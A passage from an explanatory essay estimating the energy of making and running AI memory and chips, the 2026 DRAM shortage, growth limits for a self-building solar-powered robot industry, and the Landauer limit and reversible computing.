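A second check agrees better with the estimates above. TechInsights' *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025) projects that the average AI GPU will have a carbon footprint of over a tonne by 2029, nearly seven times that of an H100, which implies about 145 kilograms for the H100. At the American intensity, that is at most 320 kilowatt-hours. The estimates above give 200 kilowatt-hours for the H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM and about 30 for its processor, and the total of about 230 is within that limit. But TechInsights says the processor has so far caused most of the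 emissions, so 0.84 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte may well be too high.

Studies also disagree about packaging. *Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023) attributes 42% of DRAM's embodied carbon to it, several times its share of the energy in the Oak Ridge study. Differences between electricity grids could hardly explain such a large gap, so the studies probably count different things. *ForgetMeNot* (2025) compares modules from the three big makers and finds that emissions per gigabyte barely change with module size, so it is at least reasonable to scale a per-gigabyte figure up to a whole server.

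### How much electricity chip factories use

Nagapurkar and Das estimate that the industry made the equivalent of 23 million 200-millimetre wafers a month in 2018. Their range for all kinds of chip is 9 to 38 megajoules of primary energy per square centimetre, so this production would take between 190 and 780 TWh a year. If three quarters of that energy went to generating the factories' electricity, the factories used roughly 50 to 200 TWh of electricity. The lower half of this range is more likely for 2018 because many of the wafers carried older and simpler chips, but production has grown since. For comparison, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025.

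Only a small part of this goes into AI chips. TechInsights estimates that making AI GPUs caused 1.8 million tonnes of emissions in 2024 and will cause 21.6 million in 2030. If all of those emissions came from electricity as carbon-intensive as America's, making the GPUs would have taken 4 TWh in 2024 and would take 48 TWh in 2030. AI data centres used around 170 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects that to triple by 2030. Making the chips would therefore take about a tenth as much electricity as running them in 2030, up from about a fortieth. A country short of power would have to divide it between chip factories and data centres.

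Memory is the main reason for the increase. TechInsights expects the average AI processor in 2030 to have about 250 HBM dies, six times as many as today.

### When running a chip overtakes making it

The break-even time is how long a chip must run before its operating energy equals its embodied energy. Let E be the embodied energy in kilowatt-hours, P the chip's average power in kilowatts and u the building's PUE, which adds the energy for cooling. The break-even time in hours is

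t = E / (P × u)

One HBM4 stack has an embodied energy of about 90 kilowatt-hours. Micron (2026) announced that the stack can transfer more than 2.8 terabytes a second and is over 20% more power-efficient than its predecessor, but the announcement gives no wattage. Suppose that it draws 30 watts on average. At that rate, the five stacks on an H100 would account for about a fifth of the GPU's 700 watts. With Smith and colleagues' average PUE of 1.145, the break-even time is

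90 / (0.03 × 1.145) ≈ 2,600 hours

An HBM stack in steady use takes less than four months to consume as much energy as was needed to make it. Over five years, it uses about 17 times that amount. If making HBM takes five times as much energy as making DDR5, the four months rises to six.

Ordinary memory takes longer to use as much energy as went into making it. According to Micron, a 128-gigabyte DDR5 module draws 9.7 watts in operation. Its chips took about 107 kilowatt-hours to make, so the break-even time is 13 months. Micron's new 256-gigabyte module has twice the capacity but draws only 11.1 watts, which raises the break-even time to almost two years. As memory becomes more efficient to run, manufacturing accounts for a larger share of its total energy use.

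Idle DRAM still has to refresh its data, often every 32 milliseconds. Patel and colleagues say that refreshing can account for 10% or more of a chip's power. If an idle module draws a fifth of its operating power, the 128-gigabyte module would need five and a half years to use as much energy as it took to make, longer than the five years an AI server is likely to last. But this result depends heavily on the estimate of embodied energy. At the 0.1 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte implied by SK Hynix's carbon figure, the idle module would reach that point in about eight months.

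Nagapurkar and Das reached a similar conclusion for a DRAM chip in an office computer used eight hours a day for three years. Making and packaging the chip accounted for 71% of its lifetime energy, and using it accounted for 28%. If a server ran the same chip in the same way around the clock for five years, use would take almost three times as much energy as production.

Breakdowns can shorten a chip's life. HBM caused about 72 (17%) of the 419 failures in Meta's 54-day training run on H100s. A technician can swap a DDR5 module in a minute but can't do the same with HBM, which is part of the GPU package. If every HBM fault had destroyed its GPU, Meta would have lost 3% of the GPUs a year at that rate, along with the energy used to make them. The real losses were probably smaller, since a restart clears some memory errors.

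### Keeping a result or computing it again

A computer that may need a result later can either store it, which uses memory, or discard it and recompute it, which uses processor time. Companies that run chatbots face this choice whenever a user pauses.

As a language model reads a text, it calculates two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for each token (a word or part of a word). The model uses these lists to relate each new token to the earlier ones, a process called attention. It stores the lists in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again before continuing.

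Take a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and 80 layers. In each layer, the key and the value of a token each consist of 1,024 numbers of two bytes. The cache for one token takes up

2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 33 gigabytes, nearly a whole HBM4 stack.

Recomputing the cache takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^16 in total. Comparing every token with the earlier ones adds another 1.3 × 10^16. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need 68 seconds for both. Including its share of the server and cooling, it draws about a kilowatt, so the computation uses 19 watt-hours. At the rental price of $2.40 an hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, the computation costs 4.5 cents.

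Storing the cache costs more the longer the user is away. Storage is the better choice until its running total exceeds the cost of recomputing:

break-even time = cost of recomputing / cost of storing for one hour

Holding a 33-gigabyte cache in new, idle DDR5 memory takes about 0.6 watts, including cooling. The energy used to make the memory, spread over five years, adds another 0.6 watts. After about 16 hours, storing the cache has used more energy than recomputing it would.

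The break-even time in money depends on the price of memory. According to Tom's Hardware, a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit sold for about $392 in August 2026, compared with $110 to $140 a year earlier. At the 2026 price, 33 gigabytes cost about $404, or 0.9 cents an hour over five years before interest, which makes the break-even time five hours. At the earlier price it would have been about 15 hours. Large buyers pay different prices from the public, but theirs have also risen steeply.

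| Where the operator keeps the cache | Break-even time in energy | Break-even time in money |
|---|---|---|
| HBM on a busy GPU | 2.3 hours | 3 minutes |
| New DDR5 at the 2026 price | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| New DDR5 at the 2025 price | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| DDR5 already installed and otherwise empty | 33 hours | 8 weeks |

The energy and cost calculations differ most for HBM. The first row again assumes that idle memory draws a fifth of its operating power. The cache would fill 41% of an H100's memory, which other users' conversations could occupy instead, so keeping it there costs 41% of the GPU's rent, about $1 an hour. An operator would keep the cache in HBM for two hours to save electricity, but should move it within three minutes to save money. Copying it to ordinary DRAM and back takes seconds, so moving it is usually better than deleting it.

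The last row includes only the cost of electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour. It leaves out the cost of making the memory because the operator has already paid for it and nobody else needs the space. Memory already in the building can therefore be worth using for results that would not justify buying more.

All these break-even times assume that the user comes back. If only half of users do, the operator should halve the times. They also depend on the length of the conversation, because the cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while part of the work of recomputing it grows with the square of that number. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the times are a little over half as long.

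If a cache would sit in memory for between 5 and 16 hours before being reused, an operator who buys DDR5 at the August price saves money by deleting it and recomputing it later, but uses more energy. High memory prices therefore raise electricity use slightly, because they make recomputing the cheaper choice more often.

### What caused the memory shortage

The contract prices that large customers pay for conventional DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. This brought prices to about three and a half times their level at the end of 2025. The increases slowed in the third quarter because makers of consumer electronics had reached the limit of what they could pass on to their customers, not because supply had improved.

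AI caused much of the extra demand. The European think tank interface notes that Nvidia increased the memory on each GPU from 192 to 288 gigabytes between two recent products. A gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory, so switching wafers to HBM reduces the total supply. A manufacturer that moved 20% of its wafers would make 20% less ordinary memory and gain only a third of that amount in HBM, so its total output would fall by about 13%.

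Factories could not make up the difference quickly. In the past, manufacturers increased output by fitting more bits on each wafer, but those gains have slowed. Wccftech's *Micron Warns Memory Crunch Will Outlast 2026* cites a note in which JPMorgan attributes the slowdown to smaller improvements between generations and larger HBM dies. Most additional supply now has to come from new factories, which take years to build and equip.

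Manufacturers have the money to build new factories. S&P Global reports that Micron forecast revenue of $33.5 billion for one quarter with a gross margin of 81%, which gives a gross profit of about $27 billion. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that the company planned to invest roughly that much in the whole financial year. Over half of the increase in investment it plans for the following year will go to construction.

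Companies had good reasons not to build factories earlier. More than 20 firms made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but repeated price collapses drove most of them out, and three now have over 95% of the market. In August 2025 the consultancy Objective Analysis (2025) still warned that oversupply was inevitable and forecast slow sales of DDR memory. A manufacturer that had begun a large factory in 2023 would have made very large profits, but few could have known that at the time.

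Factory capacity, rather than electricity, limited how much memory the industry could make. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the 2,000 kilowatt-hours that a factory uses on a wafer cost about $200, while the 3,100 gigabytes on it would sell for about $38,000 at the August retail price. Chipmakers could pay several times the normal price for power with little effect on their finances, although a particular factory may still have to wait for a grid connection.

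That constraint will probably last for several years. Micron said that supply could remain tight for at least two more years and that it could not tell when supply and demand would balance again, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and demand to exceed production into 2030. Both companies profit from high prices and from customers who sign long contracts for fear of running out, so their forecasts may be somewhat too pessimistic.

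## A solar-powered industry that builds more of itself

An industry that ran on its own solar panels could use part of its power to have robots build more solar farms, chip factories and data centres. No such industry exists, because people still do much of the work. Its growth rate would depend largely on how quickly its panels generated as much energy as was used to make them.

### The growth formula

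Let P be the industry's average power output, s the share of it that goes to building, and τ the energy payback time of everything the industry builds. Each new watt of output takes τ watt-years of energy to build, so the industry adds sP/τ of new output a year. If equipment lasts L years, about 1/L of it wears out annually. The growth rate is therefore

g = s/τ − 1/L

Suppose that equipment repays its energy in 1.5 years and lasts 25, and that half the power goes to building. Then

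g = 0.5/1.5 − 1/25 = 0.293 a year

The industry's output doubles about every 2.4 years (ln 2 / 0.293). Replacing what wears out takes only 6% of its power.

Chips wear out sooner than panels. If they last five years, the average rate of wear depends on how much of the industry's embodied energy is in chips:

| Share of embodied energy in chips | Wear per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
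| None | 0.040 | 0.293 | 2.4 years |
| A quarter | 0.080 | 0.253 | 2.7 years |
| All | 0.200 | 0.133 | 5.2 years |

The true share is probably small. By the estimates in the previous section, an H100 and its memory take roughly 230 kilowatt-hours to make. They need a kilowatt in use, and at an energy payback time of 1.5 years, a solar supply for that kilowatt would take 13,140 kilowatt-hours to build. The GPU and memory therefore account for less than 2% of the total manufacturing energy, and replacing them every five years barely slows growth. In the 100 MW desert design, however, the hardware costs about seven times as much per year as its power.

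The formula also overstates wear in a fast-growing industry, where most equipment is new. If every machine lasted exactly five years instead of failing at a steady rate, the growth rate in the last row would be about 0.225 per year, and output would double in about three years.

### Running computers now or building more

The industry must choose between using its power to compute now and using it to build more equipment. Each kilowatt-hour used for building yields about 1/τ kilowatt-hours in every later year, where τ is the energy payback time in years. If computing is equally valuable whenever it happens before a deadline, building is worthwhile as long as the new equipment can generate the energy used to build it before then. With a payback time of 1.5 years and a 25-year life, that takes 1.55 years once wear is included.

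The best plan on these assumptions is to put all the power into building until 1.55 years before the deadline, then switch it all to computing. The table gives the total energy available for computing, in years of the original power supply's output.

| Deadline | Computing only | Half building throughout | Building first, then computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 5.7 | 13 |
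| 10 years | 8.2 | 30 | 300 |

With a one-year deadline, the best plan is to build nothing. The figure of 300 is an upper limit because it assumes that the industry can switch to computing instantly and that building takes no computing, although real factories would need computers to control the robots.

Without a deadline, building more of the industry first is better than computing now unless a year's delay reduces the value of the computing by more than 47%. Future improvements in chips strengthen the case for waiting, since later chips will perform more operations with the same energy.

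Computing now can still be the better choice if it helps the industry grow. Suppose the industry cuts the building share from 50% to 40% for one year and uses the difference for research that permanently lowers the payback time from 1.5 to 1.4 years. Its growth rate is about 0.067 lower that year and 0.024 higher in every later year, so it catches up in less than three years.

### Measured payback times

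At good sites, today's solar panels take about a year or less to generate as much energy as was used to make them. NREL, an American government laboratory, put this time at 0.5 to 1.2 years for American systems, with a benchmark of 0.6, in *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024). Its figures also count the energy used to operate and dispose of a solar farm. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute, gives about one year, compared with a working life of about 20 years.

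A solar panel's energy payback time depends heavily on where it is installed. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports an earlier Fraunhofer calculation that the same Chinese-made panel would have a payback time of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. Payback times have also fallen as manufacturers have learned to use less silicon, from about 16 grams per watt of panel capacity in 2004 to two grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE.

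These figures may be too low for a self-building industry. Such studies usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power plant would have burned to produce the same electricity, and that fuel contains about three times as much energy as the electricity. An industry that runs only on panels has no fuel to save. The 0.6-year benchmark would stay the same if all the energy used to make the panels were already electricity, but it would rise to 1.8 years if all of it were heat from fuel that the industry had to replace with an equal amount of electricity. The 1.5 years in the worked example is within this range, though batteries would lengthen it.

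### An estimate from economic accounts

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has used American economic accounts to estimate the payback time of solar electricity. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains the argument for general readers.

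The accounts, known as input-output tables, record what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover about 400 industries, and replaced the human labour in them with robots costing $30,000 each and with computing services. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

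The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, which leaves 50 cents to invest. If it takes $2 of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the industry can grow by 25% a year. With hundreds of industries, the same balance has to hold for steel, machine tools, electricity and everything else at once:

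x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of outputs, A the materials needed per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, K the stock of equipment and g the growth rate.

The tables also give a payback time for each sector, which is how long its equipment must run to produce enough of the sector's product to replace that equipment. This includes the product that suppliers use along the way. The sector cannot grow faster than one divided by its payback time. For an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar farms, Binder's calculation gives:

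| Sector | Payback time | Growth bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | 1.57 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.6 |

Electricity is by far the tightest limit on growth. Even if all of it went to building more solar farms, the supply would take at least 1.1 years to double. The economy as a whole grows more slowly, at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, because it must also build the factories that make the panels and all its other equipment.

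The 1.57 years is a reasonable but indirect check on the measured figures. The tables record dollars, so the calculation assumes that spending on a product is a good guide to the electricity used to make it. It also leaves out storage. In a separate version of the model, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum growth rate at 0.68 a year for solar power at projected 2030 costs, and at 0.45 with four hours of batteries. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed. The desert design needed 18 hours, so a solar industry would grow more slowly than that unless its factories stopped after dark.

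An economy that began with few robots would also take time to approach its maximum growth rate. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first, then only two years to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the initial outside investment in the robot economy does not affect its eventual growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.48 a year, ten times the initial investment would put the economy only about five years ahead.

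### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought, the research organisation behind the orbital cost study, uses the term "industrial explosion" for physical growth that keeps speeding up. In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without human workers, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

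Binder's main estimate assumes no new technology, so growth settles at a constant rate. In Forethought's account, each doubling makes the next one faster because producers learn from experience. Its essay *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

If robots took a year to double at first, their doubling time would fall below a week after about two years at the fast end of that range and ten years at the slow end. The number of robots would have grown 64-fold at the fast end and a billionfold at the slow end. A 1 GW solar industry that grew a billionfold would need more sunlight than Earth intercepts, so at the slow end it would run out of sunlight before it reached weekly doubling.

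One reader objected that a solar-powered factory could not double as quickly as the essay claimed. The growth formula supports that objection for today's panels. Even if nothing wore out and all the power went to building, doubling in a week would need a payback time of about ten days.

Binder examined whether such panels are possible. He designed a thin plastic film with two light-absorbing layers that would last one year, since a fast-growing industry gains little from equipment that lasts for decades. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, he calculated a doubling time of 16 days. His calculation makes doubling within weeks physically plausible, but nobody has built such a system, and the design depends on materials that nobody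 yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested only for hundreds of hours.

### Mining, construction, chips and land

Mining is unlikely to slow the first few doublings much. As ore quality falls, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines could need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, but Binder finds that costlier mineral mining would lower the economy's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. The iodine and caesium in his thin panels would be a more serious problem. Building 100 terawatts of these panels, about 30 times the world's present electricity use, would exhaust known reserves of both elements. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

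Construction time matters more. If equipment starts work T years after the industry spends the energy to build it, the growth rate satisfies

g = (1/τ) × e^(−gT)

before wear and with all power going to building. SEIA's *Speed to Deploy*, from the American solar industry's trade association, gives an average development time of 1.44 years for a solar plant. If the industry spent all the energy at the start, a delay of that length would cut the solar electricity bound from 0.64 to 0.37 a year. Builders actually spend the energy gradually, so half the delay is a better guide, and the bound is then 0.46.

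Better panels help much less when construction is slow. With a half-year construction delay, cutting the payback time from 1.5 years to ten days, a 55-fold reduction, raises the growth rate only about eightfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI would eliminate permitting time and build as fast as the best projects today. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

Specialised chip tools are harder to assess. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could become the bottleneck, because more money may not speed up an industry with such complexity and long lead times. Another suggested that production of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits would be the hardest to expand, and that older kinds of chip would be easier. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy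 needs, so it could offset the long lead times by expanding chip production early. But he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that the broad sectors he used might hide a bottleneck.

The current memory shortage supports the critics because even very profitable manufacturers cannot end it quickly. The ten-day payback time for computing is therefore weak evidence that the supply of advanced chips could double quickly.

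Land would not limit a small industry. At the density of the desert design, a continuous gigawatt takes up about 96 square kilometres. Paces found enough suitable land in the American Southwest for 1,200 GW. An industry that started with 1 GW would need about ten doublings to fill it, which would take about 24 years at a growth rate of 0.293 a year or 11 years at 0.64. Half of that land would still be empty one doubling before it was full, so a shortage could arrive suddenly. For the whole planet, sunlight and waste heat set the final limit.

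The limiting input therefore changes with the assumptions. These rates are upper bounds with everything reinvested:

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time | Limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods and fuels | 1.15 | 7 months | Energy |
| Today's methods, with free energy | 1.5 | 6 months | Machine tools and steel |
| Today's methods, all power from solar | 0.48 | 17 months | Solar electricity |
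| Ten-day solar system | 16 | 16 days | Factories and the time to build them |
| Advanced chip tools remain scarce | No estimate | No estimate | Chips |

### Whether people would allow it

All these rates depend on people letting the industry grow. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories could move to another, and a country that refused the robots would fall behind its rivals. If production doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. Even an agreement between the United States and China would work only if it stopped every other country from building the machines.

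This is a good reason to doubt that one country's ban would be enough, but it does not show that every effort to limit growth would fail. When Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), an interview with Binder, appeared on an online forum, an introductory note said Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder's case against lasting restraint rests on a judgement about politics, not on his calculations about materials and machines.

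Another reader asked who would buy so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings of output. After that, growth would depend more on what the owners of the machines wanted, and one reply suggested that they might use the output for arms races.

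People could also slow the industry without banning it by keeping more of its electricity for themselves. In the worked example with 25-year equipment, half the power went to building and output doubled every 2.4 years. If only a tenth went to building, output would double every 26 years.

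## Erasing a bit or storing it in new memory

A solar-powered industry has to divide its energy between running computers and building more of them. A similar choice arises whenever a computer no longer needs a bit. It can erase the bit and reuse the space, which gives off heat, or keep the bit and store the next result in new memory, which takes energy to build. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but that minimum is so small that building memory to avoid it would not save energy today.

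### The Landauer limit

Imagine a memory made of a box with one gas molecule inside and a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, and an operator can do this without knowing where the molecule is:

1. Remove the partition, so that the molecule can move through the whole box.
2. Push a piston slowly in from the right until it reaches the middle.
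3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

The molecule pushes back on the piston with an average pressure of kT/V. V is the volume left to it, T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume is the integral of that pressure from V/2 to V:

W = kT ln 2

The walls keep the molecule at a constant temperature, so it gains no energy and all the work leaves the box as heat.

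The minimum energy needed to erase a bit does not depend on the mechanism. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy (a measure of how many states a system could be in) falls by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that usually means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this principle in 1961.

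At room temperature (300 K), the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is 2.87 × 10^-23 joules, a hundred times less. Refrigerating a computer on Earth to 3 K would not save energy, because even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat at 3 K, but a surface that cold gives off 100 million times less heat per square metre than one at 300 K.

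Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) that the heat is not always wasted, because erasing a truly random bit moves its entropy into the surroundings, and an operator could in principle move it back. But most of the bits a computer erases are not random, because it calculated them from other data. Erasing such a bit by the method above wastes kT ln 2, since removing the partition lets the molecule spread out without doing useful work.

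Some critics have called Landauer's principle false, and the philosophers John Earman and John Norton have argued that it only restates the second law. Bennett largely accepts their point but thinks the principle is still useful because it corrects the old belief that every step of a computation must require about kT of energy. Experiments have confirmed the principle's predictions, according to *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017). Real erasures take more energy than the limit if they have to be quick. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) discusses this problem, called finite-time erasure.

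### Computing without erasing

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett proved that useful computers do not have to erase information, although Landauer had believed they did. Bennett's machine runs the program while saving a record of every step, then copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program backwards, which returns the record to blank and leaves only the original input and the answer.

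Suppose, for example, that a small circuit has to compute whether four input bits, a, b, c and d, are all 1. It uses a reversible gate that acts on three bits, flipping the third if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changing nothing. Applying the gate twice restores the original state. The circuit starts with three blank bits, p, q and r, and the table shows their values when all four inputs are 1.

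| Step | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip p if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip q if c and d are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Flip r if p and q are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is in r after step 3, but p and q still hold intermediate results. Erasing them would give off at least 5.7 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, while keeping them would mean using two new blank bits for the next calculation. Steps 4 and 5 make p and q blank again without erasing any information. This "uncomputing" takes five steps instead of three, but a million such calculations would need only a million and two blank bits instead of three million.

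Long programs need much more temporary memory, because the record grows with every step. A program of 10^12 steps needs about 10^12 records, even if the original used only 10^6 units of memory. Bennett reduced this by dividing the program into segments and clearing the record after each one, keeping only a snapshot of the machine's state. With v steps and snapshots of size s, the temporary memory falls to

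2√(vs)

In the example, that is 2 × 10^9 units, a 500-fold saving, but the program takes about twice as long as it would with the full record.

Later researchers studied how far this exchange of time for memory can go. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes a method of Bennett's that computes a program's state at the midpoint, uses it to reach the end, then uncomputes it, and treats each half in the same way. Doubling the program's length triples the work but adds only one snapshot. A program of 1,024 segments would need 59,049 segment runs and 11 snapshots, compared with 2,047 runs and 1,024 snapshots if the machine kept every snapshot. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* concludes that memory limits such methods more than time does, and shows that a limited number of erasures can reduce the memory they need.

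### Blank memory as fuel

Blank memory can also replace energy directly. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, notes that a tape full of zeros can act as fuel. If an operator knows that the molecule in the box is on the left, the operator can let it push a piston to the right and do kT ln 2 of work, drawing heat from the surroundings. Afterwards the molecule could be anywhere in the box, so the operator has turned a blank bit into a random one. A gigabyte of zeros could provide 2.3 × 10^-11 joules of work this way.

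Using one blank bit therefore saves exactly the energy needed to erase one. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that creating a zeroed bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, in addition to the work of making the hardware. A manufacturer who builds memory so that someone else can avoid erasing has therefore already spent at least that much energy per bit. Order that already exists in nature is an exception, because the manufacturer doesn't have to create it.

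The comparison is far more lopsided with real hardware. The table combines the Landauer limit, figures for modern chips from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), and the earlier estimate that making a gigabyte of DDR5 takes 0.84 kilowatt-hours.

| | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at the limit, 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
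| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One sixteen-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 250 million |
| Reading or writing one bit of DRAM | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |
| Making one bit of DRAM | 3.8 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^17 |

On today's chips, storing a bit in new memory instead of erasing an old one saves no energy. Writing to a new bit takes as much energy as overwriting an old one, because nearly all of that energy goes into charging wires and circuits. Making a bit of DRAM also takes as much energy as using it about 75 million times.

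Adding memory to avoid erasing bits would hardly help even if chips reached the Landauer limit. A bit of DRAM would have to prevent 1.3 × 10^17 erasures to save as much energy as was used to make it. If a reversible computer filled and uncomputed that bit every ten nanoseconds, this would take about 42 years. At the lowest estimate of manufacturing energy, 0.1 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, it would still take five years, and both figures assume that the reversible steps use no energy. Memory is still worth building to avoid repeating long calculations, as chatbot operators do.

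### How far ordinary chips can improve

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips will stop improving at about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, far short of the 250-million-fold gain that would bring chips to the Landauer limit.

Such chips represent a 1 as electric charge on transistors and wires, and lose nearly all the energy of that charge as heat when they switch. The energy per operation is therefore the sum of two parts:

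E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor and N is the number of transistors that switch, each assumed to have one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), L is its length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges.

A reliable switch is assumed to need between 10 and 350 times the energy of the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would too often flip a switch that used less. A four-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. In the middle of these ranges, wires use about as much energy as transistors. Wires are also hard to improve, because their capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

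The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with each operation using about 74,000 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation either way gives a wide range, from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's figure.

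An older forum post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, calculated that transistors in 2020 used 1,175 times the Landauer limit per switch and concluded that a thousandfold improvement remained possible. That estimate is probably too optimistic for conventional chips because it leaves out the extra energy needed for reliability.

At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, efficiency would reach the 207-fold ceiling in 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release. The range of 40 to 1,000 times puts that date between about 2033 and 2043. Four years at that rate would already have raised efficiency nearly fourfold, leaving a possible further gain of roughly 50 times. Moving from sixteen-bit to four-bit arithmetic could improve efficiency by up to another factor of 16, but only for work that tolerates the lower precision.

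The ceiling matters most if hardware keeps getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues point out that it limits how much computing a given budget can buy, however cheap chips become, because buyers still have to pay for electricity.

### Why reversible chips are not in use

Reversible chips could pass this ceiling because they recover the energy stored in their circuits instead of turning it into heat. They move charge gradually, a method called adiabatic switching. Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign and are very difficult to make with conventional digital circuits. The start-up Vaire Computing has been developing reversible chips, but the processors in today's data centres are still irreversible.

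Some natural processes come much closer to the limit. Bennett reports that the molecules that copy DNA and build proteins use 20 to 100 kT per step, or about 30 to 140 times the Landauer limit. They move back and forth at random with a slight forward drift, and they lose less energy per step as the drift slows. He also discusses an ideal computer made of colliding billiard balls, which would lose no energy even at full speed. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an initial error of one part in 10^15 would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions.

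Slow computing brings back the choice between running and building, because doing the same work at a lower speed takes more chips. Suppose that a reversible chip took as much energy to make as an H100 with its memory, about 230 kilowatt-hours, and used the same 700 watts at full speed. Suppose also that its energy per operation fell in proportion to its speed. Using n times as many chips at 1/n of the speed for five years would take

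30,660/n + 230n kilowatt-hours

The total is lowest, at 5,300 kilowatt-hours, when n is about 11.5. This is less than a fifth of the energy one chip would use at full speed.

The financial result is the opposite. By the earlier estimate, AI hardware costs about eleven times as much per year as its electricity. Doubling the number of chips would therefore add about eleven times the electricity bill to save half of it. Slowing down saves money only when electricity costs more than hardware, so cheap chips would help reversible computing more than a modest rise in power prices would.

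### Saving energy until the universe cools

If chips ever approached the Landauer limit, the temperature at which they gave off heat would matter. Sandberg and colleagues use this to suggest an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens. They propose that advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder, and call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

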